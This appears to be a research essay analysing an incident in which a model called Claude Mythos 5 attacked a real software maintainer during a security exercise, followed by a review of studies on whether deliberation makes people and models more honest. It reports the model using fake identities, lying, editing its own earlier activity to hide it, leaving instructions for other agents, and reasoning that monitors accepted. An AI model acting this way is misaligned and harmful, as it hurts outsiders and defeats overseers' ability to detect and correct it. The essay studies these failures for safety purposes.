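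The model submitted a change that contained malicious code. To get the change accepted, it researched the people who ran the project and created several fake identities to pressure the maintainer, the person who approves changes. When another developer warned publicly that the code was malicious, the model called the problem an honest mistake. It then pretended to correct the code while trying to add the malicious part again. It also edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new name. The maintainer never approved the change, and the run ended when the model reached its text limit.

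The Institute had told the model to find the flag, and an obstacle triggered the model's planning. Each lie dealt with the latest obstacle, much as the billing agent's second lie dealt with the auditor's question about its first.

The plan persisted partly in written notes. When a long run fills the space a model has for text, the software asks the model to summarize its progress, and the model continues from that summary, which can include a plan for an attack. One agent also left public messages on GitHub that offered to work with other agents on the same exercise and explained how to reuse accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used these messages. They could continue the effort without sharing any lasting desire with the first agent, because they had the same task and could read what it had written.

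### Replays with a real target

On October 23, 2026, the Institute and Anthropic published separate investigations. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test*, 2026). UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) presents the Institute's work, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes it in full.

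The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted its malicious change. They replaced the model's word for the developers, "personas", with "people", then made up to 16 further edits. Some added statements that the developers were real and outside the scope of the exercise, or that an attack would have real consequences for them. Others removed details that the model had treated as signs of a simulation. The researchers then either let the model continue from the edited summary or asked it a direct question about the maintainer. Another AI system generated the internet's responses, so none of the model's actions reached anyone.

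After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it continued with the task, it kept attacking. With all 16 edits in place, it did so in every one of 25 runs. (The researchers counted preparing an attack as well as attempting one.)

Two of the edits also contained notes that nothing in the test network used the project's software, so attacking it wouldn't lead to the flag. A planner that checked its plan against these notes should have dropped the attack for that reason, whatever it thought about harm. Mythos 5 continued, which fits the Institute's earlier finding that models hardly respond to whether misbehaving would work.

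The researchers then added a section headed with an order not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, which they found concerning. But it didn't attack in the other 22, whereas 16 pieces of information had not prevented the attack in any run. The new section also repeated that the developers were real and told the model to undo what it had done, so the experiment doesn't show which part made the difference.

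Even after the edits, the summary listed the attack among the model's next steps, with directions for carrying it out, alongside the information that it would hurt strangers. Paglieri and colleagues' game-playing agent learned to follow whatever plan was in its context, and some of Mythos 5's persistence may have a similar cause. A replay that kept the facts about the developers but removed the attack from the next steps would show how much of it does.

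Other models also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found this in six of the seven models they compared, all except Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. But when they asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and behaviour was clear in just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5).

### What the reasoning showed

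Models often attacked without considering harm. In the replays, their reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in 11% to 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model. When Mythos 5 did consider possible harm, it often concluded that the maintainer was part of the simulation.

Its arguments for this were poor. When asked whether the maintainer was real, in 90% of its answers it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. In 17% it argued that a real exercise would never permit an attack on a stranger, which assumes that the exercise permitted this attack. In 12% it treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a simulation, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026.

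The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning, probably aimed at finishing the task. But the maintainer was real, and a model that said so had little need of a bad argument, which makes the one-sidedness weaker evidence of motivated reasoning. The stronger evidence is that Mythos 5 used more invalid arguments than less capable models from the same company, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

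Mythos 5's stated beliefs about the maintainer seem to have followed its actions. The best evidence comes from asking it the same questions after every turn of an attack. The longer the attack went on, the more often it said that the maintainer was simulated and that attacking would help with the task. But when another model, Claude Opus 5, reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen in the 25 runs, it judged that the evidence counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, for a link in one, and neither way in six.

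### Four other incidents

In September, Anthropic had published an assessment of four other incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. These exercises differed from the Institute's in one important respect. The instructions said that there was no internet access, and a configuration error had left it open. The models behaved quite differently from one another:

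| Model | What it did | How it treated the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed | Kept saying that the internet was simulated, despite strong signs that it was real |
| Internal research model | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped | Tested whether the internet was real, at first drew the wrong conclusion, and later corrected it |
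| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with the same name as its fictional target | Recognized that the company was real but assumed that it was a permitted target |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |

Anthropic identified biased reasoning as one problem and recklessness as another, meaning a willingness to keep trying to solve the task even when this could do harm. It found no attempt to conceal anything and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. It also withdrew its July explanation that the models had attacked because they believed their targets were simulated. That explanation had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs.

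In replays of the Mythos 5 incident, clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed separate copies of the model the same computer output without the history of the task, and these copies were much more likely to recognize that it came from a real system. The model could evidently interpret the evidence correctly when it wasn't in the middle of an attack.

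The other two models that Anthropic studied in depth responded better. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added hints that the attack was unauthorized. The internal model stopped as soon as it realized its target was real, but this may have been chance, because it continued in most replays.

These four incidents differ most clearly from the Institute's test in their lack of concealment, and the tasks may explain why. Mythos 5 could publish its package without anyone's approval, although the package deceived whoever installed it. In the Institute's test, one person had to accept the malicious change and another had objected to it, so hiding what the change did and who was behind it became a step toward the flag. An agent that had never concealed anything might therefore start once its plan depended on someone's trust.

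### Three explanations

The first explanation is that a drive to finish the task called on planning while nothing activated the model's tendency to avoid harm. The second is that the model was serving a hidden goal that lasts across situations. The third is that it sincerely believed everyone involved was simulated, in which case lying to the maintainer was like bluffing in a game. They predict different results for the replays:

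| Test | Task drive, concern for harm inactive | Lasting hidden goal | Sincere belief in a simulation | Mythos 5 in the replays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The notes say that the target is real | Attacks, unless the notes activate the concern | Attacks only if this serves the hidden goal | Stops | Attacked in 25 of 25 runs |
| The notes also order it not to attack | Mostly stops, if it treats the order as part of the task | Stops if it expects someone to check | Stops | Attacked in 3 of 25 runs |
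| Someone asks whether an attack would do harm | Says yes, because the question activates the concern | Gives the answer that best protects the goal | Says yes only if it has accepted that the target is real | Usually said yes after about four edits |
| The attack goes on and the evidence points to a real target | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Becomes more likely to say that the target is real | Became more likely to say that it was simulated |

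A sincere belief that it was in a simulation explains the results worst. Mythos 5 attacked people it described, in separate answers, as real, and it claimed to be in a simulation more often as the evidence for one got weaker. The belief may still have been sincere in some runs. In August, the Institute said it couldn't be certain when the agent had understood that its actions were real, and the internal research model seems to have been mistaken for a while.

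A lasting hidden goal is harder to rule out, because almost any behaviour could serve some goal that nobody has thought of. But a schemer in Carlsmith's sense behaves well while people are watching, and Mythos 5 knew that it was in an exercise set by someone else. A conspicuous public attack would have risked exposing a hidden goal. All its known actions, including its messages to other agents, helped with finding the flag. UK AISI concluded that the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task.

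Anthropic's assessment also contains slight evidence the other way, since Mythos 5 was more willing to admit that it might have done harm when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer. So it may slant what it tells overseers, but a habit of defending its own conduct would explain this just as well as a hidden goal. The July attack arguably counts as scheming under the broad definition in *Scheming in the wild*, which covers any covert pursuit of a misaligned goal, but nothing found so far shows that it meets Carlsmith's definition.

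The task drive best fits the model's behavior. A direct question about harm activates a concern that the work itself often doesn't, much as a direct question could activate the billing agent's honesty. The plan also ended at the flag, so it left out what would happen to anyone else, as the billing agent's short planning call did.

But Mythos 5 sometimes considered harm and attacked anyway. The Institute also ran a larger set of simulated exercises, in which the reasoning mentioned real-world harm in 40% of the runs where Mythos 5 attacked. The drive seems to have affected the world model as well as the choice of actions, by making Mythos 5 more likely to accept whatever would let it continue. Among the ways a drive can control a planner, this is closest to biasing the search, except that it biases the treatment of evidence instead of options.

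Timing may matter too. According to XenoSpectrum's account of the two investigations, recognizing the harm early made attacks less likely, but attacks almost never stopped once they had begun. A concern that arises while the planner is still choosing a plan can change that plan. Later, the attack is already in the notes as the current plan, and each new call to the planner only has to work out the next step.

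Motivated reasoning also makes this kind of agent harder to supervise. Anthropic tested automated monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or serious recklessness. These monitors would have missed the incident in which Mythos 5 published its malicious package, because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

### Why newer models attacked less

The Institute's larger set of exercises covered 100 invented scenarios, in each of which the agent had already failed many times to solve its task. The researchers measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and why it held back when it didn't:

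| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
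| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never got as far as a delivery, mainly because it met or expected practical difficulties. A low rate therefore doesn't always mean restraint, and a more capable model with the same tendencies might attack more.

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less, and Anthropic and the Institute disagree about why. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed. Its September assessment gives this some support, since adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. The Institute replies that the newer models may have recognized that their conduct was being tested. The newer Claude models raised that possibility much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs.

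A model in such an exercise may suspect that its target is simulated, which gives it an excuse to attack, or that someone is checking its behaviour, which gives it a reason not to. In Anthropic's simulated version of the incident with the malicious package, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The two newer models did this only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

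OpenAI's results show that newer models don't always attack less. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra attacked more often than its predecessors. Astra also wrote in 89% of its runs that the results it was receiving were made up, so it is unclear whether it would do the same on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such attacks as important evidence. Mythos 5 described real targets as simulated, and OpenAI has found models reasoning that they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic.

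Better training, greater awareness of tests, or both may have lowered the rates for newer Claude models. To separate these effects, researchers could weaken a model's internal representation of being tested, as others have suppressed the representation of a planned word, and rerun the same scenarios. If the attacks returned, the model's restraint depended on suspecting a test. Otherwise, training had probably changed what the model does when it thinks nobody is checking.

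## Whether deliberation makes people and models more honest

Claude Mythos 5 wrote out its reasoning while it deceived the project's maintainer, and the billing agent lied because its planner worked out that a lie would be advantageous. If planning produces lies, people and models should lie more when they think more. Psychologists have tested this on thousands of people, usually by making it harder for some of them to think.

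### Lying on impulse

Köbis et al. (2019), in *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty*, combined 73 experiments with 12,711 participants, all of whom could gain something by lying. In each experiment, one group had to rely more on intuition than the other. The experimenters arranged this in five ways:

- They set a short deadline (14 experiments).
- They gave people a demanding mental task to do at the same time, such as remembering a seven-digit number (7 experiments).
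- They tired people out beforehand, for example with a taxing task or a lack of sleep (30 experiments).
- They encouraged people to trust their intuition, or evoked emotions that go with it (11 experiments).
- They used people's native language, while the comparison group worked in a foreign one (11 experiments).

In some tasks, participants rolled a die in private and earned more for reporting a higher number. In others, they sent a message to another player, who decided whether to follow its advice.

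Overall, people lied more when they relied on intuition, which is the opposite of what the simple prediction says. But the effect depended on who paid for the lie. This table gives the odds ratios, where a figure above 1 means that intuition increased lying:

| Experiments | Abstract victim, such as the research budget | Identifiable victim, such as another participant |
|---|---|---|
| All 73 | 1.46 (57 experiments) | 0.96 (16 experiments) |
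| The 7 most precise | 1.57 (3 experiments) | 0.66 (4 experiments) |

An odds ratio of 1.46 would raise the share of liars from 30% to about 39%. An odds ratio of 0.96 is indistinguishable from no effect. Deliberation therefore seems to make people more honest when lying takes money from a research budget, and perhaps less honest when it hurts another person. Köbis et al. suggest that intuition includes a selfish impulse and an impulse not to hurt people, which may cancel out when a lie would hurt someone.

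The type of lie might matter more than the victim. All four of the precise experiments with an identifiable victim put people under time pressure in a game where they could mislead another player. To lie about a die, people only have to name a higher number, but to mislead another player, they have to work out how that player will respond. The deadline may have prevented this planning rather than brought out concern for the victim. Two experiments by Pitesa and colleagues count against this explanation because they varied the victim separately. Intuition made people more honest when another participant would lose money and less honest when the research budget would. But each group had only about 25 people.

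The result for abstract victims isn't secure either. In *Cognitive load promotes honesty* (2022), Reis, Pfister and Foerster had people report private die rolls while remembering strings of letters. Longer strings reduced lying in two of their three experiments, even though only the experimenters lost money from the lies. Another meta-analysis, *The truth about lies* (2019), found substantial evidence of publication bias in almost every measure of dishonesty, and more dishonesty in laboratories than in field studies. The sums at stake were also mostly small, so these experiments provide little evidence about how someone would decide whether to conceal a large fraud.

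### Honest people and cheaters

The average effect of deliberation on honesty could hide opposite effects in different people. According to the Will hypothesis, honest people feel temptation and overcome it with self-control, whereas according to the Grace hypothesis, they are hardly tempted in the first place.

Greene and Paxton (2009), in *Patterns of neural activity associated with honest and dishonest moral decisions*, tested this by scanning the brains of 35 people who won or lost money by predicting coin flips. Participants thought the study was about paranormal powers. On some trials they recorded their prediction beforehand, and on others they only reported afterwards whether they had been right. Fourteen people claimed an average success rate of 84% on these unverified trials, so they must have been lying. The researchers classed the 14 with the lowest rates, averaging 52%, as honest.

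The most informative trials are those where people could have lied about a wrong prediction but admitted it. The honest group took 556 milliseconds to do this, about the same as when they couldn't lie (580). The dishonest group took 800 milliseconds, against 611 when they couldn't lie. Areas linked to cognitive control, the ability to override an automatic response, were also more active in the dishonest group than when they couldn't lie, but the honest group showed no such increase. This supports the Grace hypothesis for honest people, though with only 14 people in that group, the study could have missed a small effort of will.

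In the dishonest group, some of these areas were also more active when people claimed to have won, often falsely, so the study doesn't show control working in opposite directions. *Cognitive control increases honesty in cheaters* (Speer, Smidts and Boksem, 2020) did find this, using a task that showed exactly when each person cheated. The researchers told 40 people that every pair of pictures contained three differences, and paid them 5, 20 or 40 cents for saying they had found all three. Some pairs contained only one or two. On average, people cheated on 26% of these pairs, but half cheated on 14% or fewer.

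The researchers then related cheating on each trial to activity in the left inferior frontal gyrus, a region that helps to stop automatic responses. Their estimates imply that one extra unit of activity changed the log-odds of cheating by about:

0.42 − 0.38c

Here c is how many standard deviations someone's overall rate of cheating was above the average. For an average participant, c is 0, and more activity went with more cheating. For a heavy cheater with a c of 2, the result is −0.34, so more activity went with more honesty. The sign changes when c is about 1.1, or cheating at roughly 55% of opportunities. The evidence for the reversal therefore comes from a few of the heaviest cheaters, and for most participants more activity went with more cheating.

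### Why a planner could push either way

Suppose two people have each found two differences out of three. Anna tells the truth out of habit, but she would also like the 40 cents. Ben claims the money out of habit, but he also likes to think of himself as decent. If neither stops to think, Anna is honest and Ben cheats. Thinking lets the other drive influence the choice, so it may lead Anna to cheat and Ben to tell the truth.

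This is what a hybrid agent would do if its planner had no preference for honesty or lying and served whichever drive called on it. Anna's habit works like the billing agent's honesty heuristic. Whether deliberation makes people more honest would then depend on their habits and on what else they wanted. It could make a mixed group more or less honest on average, which might be one reason the experiments disagree.

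There are several other ways to explain the brain results:

- **Deciding takes effort.** Greene and Paxton suggest that the activity may come from actively deciding whether to lie, whichever way the decision goes. People who never consider lying have no decision to make.
- **Rare responses take effort.** Speer and colleagues identified cheaters by their behaviour in the same task. An honest answer was unusual for the heaviest cheaters, and an unusual response may need more control whatever its moral content.
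- **Honest people also exert control.** Li, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive control in honesty and dishonesty under different conflict scenarios*, asked people which side of a square had more red dots. When the answer was ambiguous and money favoured one side, honest people took longer to respond than dishonest people. In a brain-imaging study, *Prefrontal connections express individual differences in intrinsic resistance to trading off honesty*, people who valued honesty highly showed tighter links between frontal regions when telling the truth cost more.
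- **The two kinds of override may differ.** If one planner helped Anna to cheat and Ben to be honest, both should use much the same circuits. The title of a later study by Speer's group, *Different Neural Mechanisms Underlie Non-habitual Honesty and Non-habitual Cheating*, suggests that they don't.

Cognitive control also differs from planning. Ben could stop himself from pressing the usual button without working out any consequences. As with other imaging findings, the brain activity might result from a choice to cheat rather than help cause it.

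An experiment that changes people's state gives better evidence about causes. In *The acute effects of stress on dishonesty*, stress made cheaters cheat considerably more and honest people cheat slightly less. The hybrid account predicts this result if stress weakens deliberate control. But that analysis left out the 10% of participants with the most extreme behaviour, and when they were included, stress mainly affected the cheaters.

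### Models that become more honest

Researchers can vary deliberation more directly in a language model, by making it answer at once or letting it write out its reasoning first. Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Think Before You Lie*, using dilemmas in which being honest meant giving something up. In one, a manager praises someone for a teammate's analysis, and the person praised would lose a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000 by correcting the mistake. The model had to choose the honest or the deceptive option, either immediately or after 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences of reasoning.

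Even without reasoning, the models favoured honesty about 80% of the time. Reasoning made honesty more likely in every model family the researchers tested, and longer reasoning generally increased the effect, though for Google's Gemini 3 Flash the length hardly mattered.

The models don't seem to have simply argued themselves into honesty. Yuan and colleagues asked another model to read the reasoning, with any announced decision removed, and predict the choice. It correctly predicted about 97% of the honest choices but only 53% of the deceptive ones. The reasoning did contain some information about the choice, although the researchers call the second figure no better than chance. Half the sample was honest and half deceptive, so if the reader wrongly predicted deception in only 3% of the honest cases, its predictions of deception were right about 95% of the time. Still, nearly half of the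 deceptive choices followed reasoning that seemed to be leading to an honest one, and someone monitoring the reasoning would have missed them.

Yuan and colleagues propose that deceptive answers are less stable than honest ones. Rewording the dilemma, sampling another answer or adding noise to the model's activations changed deceptive answers to honest ones much more often than the reverse. Reasoning might have a similar effect, by shifting the model's internal state until it settles on its usual answer. But some of this asymmetry would appear in any model that is usually honest. If a model gave random answers that were honest 80% of the time, a second try would replace 80% of its deceptive answers with honest ones and only 20% of its honest answers with deceptive ones. An experiment that blended the internal states behind two deceptive answers in Gemma 3 12B gives better evidence. In 16%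 of cases, the model's confidence in the deceptive answer dropped below one half at some point in the blend. Confidence in the honest answer never dropped that low in blends of two honest answers.

### Models that lie more

The results are different when a model has a game to win. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, had 18 models play simple games with another player. The model secretly picked A or B and sent a message about its choice before the other player picked. A model could gain by misleading its opponent in the competitive game, while both players could get their best result together in a cooperative one. Nobody told the models to deceive. Each model played every version of the game 144 times.

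Qwen3 30B Thinking and Magistral Small, both trained to reason, misreported their choices far more often in the competitive game than related models without that training. Both also misreported significantly more in the competitive game than in the cooperative one, while the related models didn't. The two reasoning models lied less when the message arrived too late to affect the other player's choice. The highest rate of lying for any model was about 50%, and at that rate an opponent can learn nothing from the messages.

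Training a model to reason also changes it in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of deliberation. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, comes closer by testing some models with reasoning switched on and off. The models play a team game in which players watch objects move between containers and have to keep track of who saw what. A player can give up half a point to tell someone what a container holds, and the rules allow lies. A convincing lie is worth the half point if an opponent who knows the right answer is about to score a point.

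With reasoning, models lied to opponents more often and chose better moments to do it, though they also told some pointless lies. Without reasoning, they often gave information away when they should have kept quiet. A lack of information explains only part of this failure. When Ackerman gave six models a list of what each player knew but did not let them reason, their success at strategic deception rose from about 15% to only 29%, with wide variation between models. They apparently still needed to work out that a lie would help. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lied less than their predecessors, so training can offset any increase in lying that reasoning causes.

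A lie in a game that permits lying resembles a bluff and shouldn't count heavily against a model. But reasoning can make ordinary answers more misleading too. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), asking GPT-4o mini to reason first increased its empty rhetoric by 20.9% and its paltering (misleading people with true statements) by 11.5%, although most models used fewer vague, evasive words when asked to reason first.

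### What the reasoning is for

These findings fit together if reasoning helps a model pursue whatever goal or leaning is already active. In the dilemmas, the model had to make a choice but had nothing to win, so its trained preference for honesty could prevail, whereas in the games it was instructed to score points. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) provides more direct evidence, from tasks in which a model had to represent a source accurately. When the source conflicted with Llama 3.1 70B's leanings, the model's answers were faithful 69.6% of the time without reasoning and 54.3% with it. Smaller models tended to add open disclaimers instead. In Claude's reasoning, the most common failure was a respectable-sounding justification for departing from the source, much like the excuses Mythos 5 found for continuing its attack.

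In *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (2026), models wrote more reasoning when told to answer untruthfully, just as people take longer to answer when told to lie. Some of the extra reasoning was about whether the instruction was a test of the models' honesty. Long reasoning before a lie could therefore serve either to plan the lie or to resist it.

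The dilemmas and the games also differ in too many ways for a firm conclusion. Yuan and colleagues measured which option a model would choose in a hypothetical dilemma, and a model that recommends honesty may still lie when it has a task to finish. One experiment could combine the two conditions by having a model write the reply to the manager itself in the dilemma about the teammate's analysis. Half the time its instructions would include the goal of securing the raise, and the researchers would vary how long it reasoned. If reasoning serves the active goal, more reasoning should increase lying when the raise is the goal and reduce lying otherwise. If honest answers are simply more stable, more reasoning should make the model more honest in both cases.
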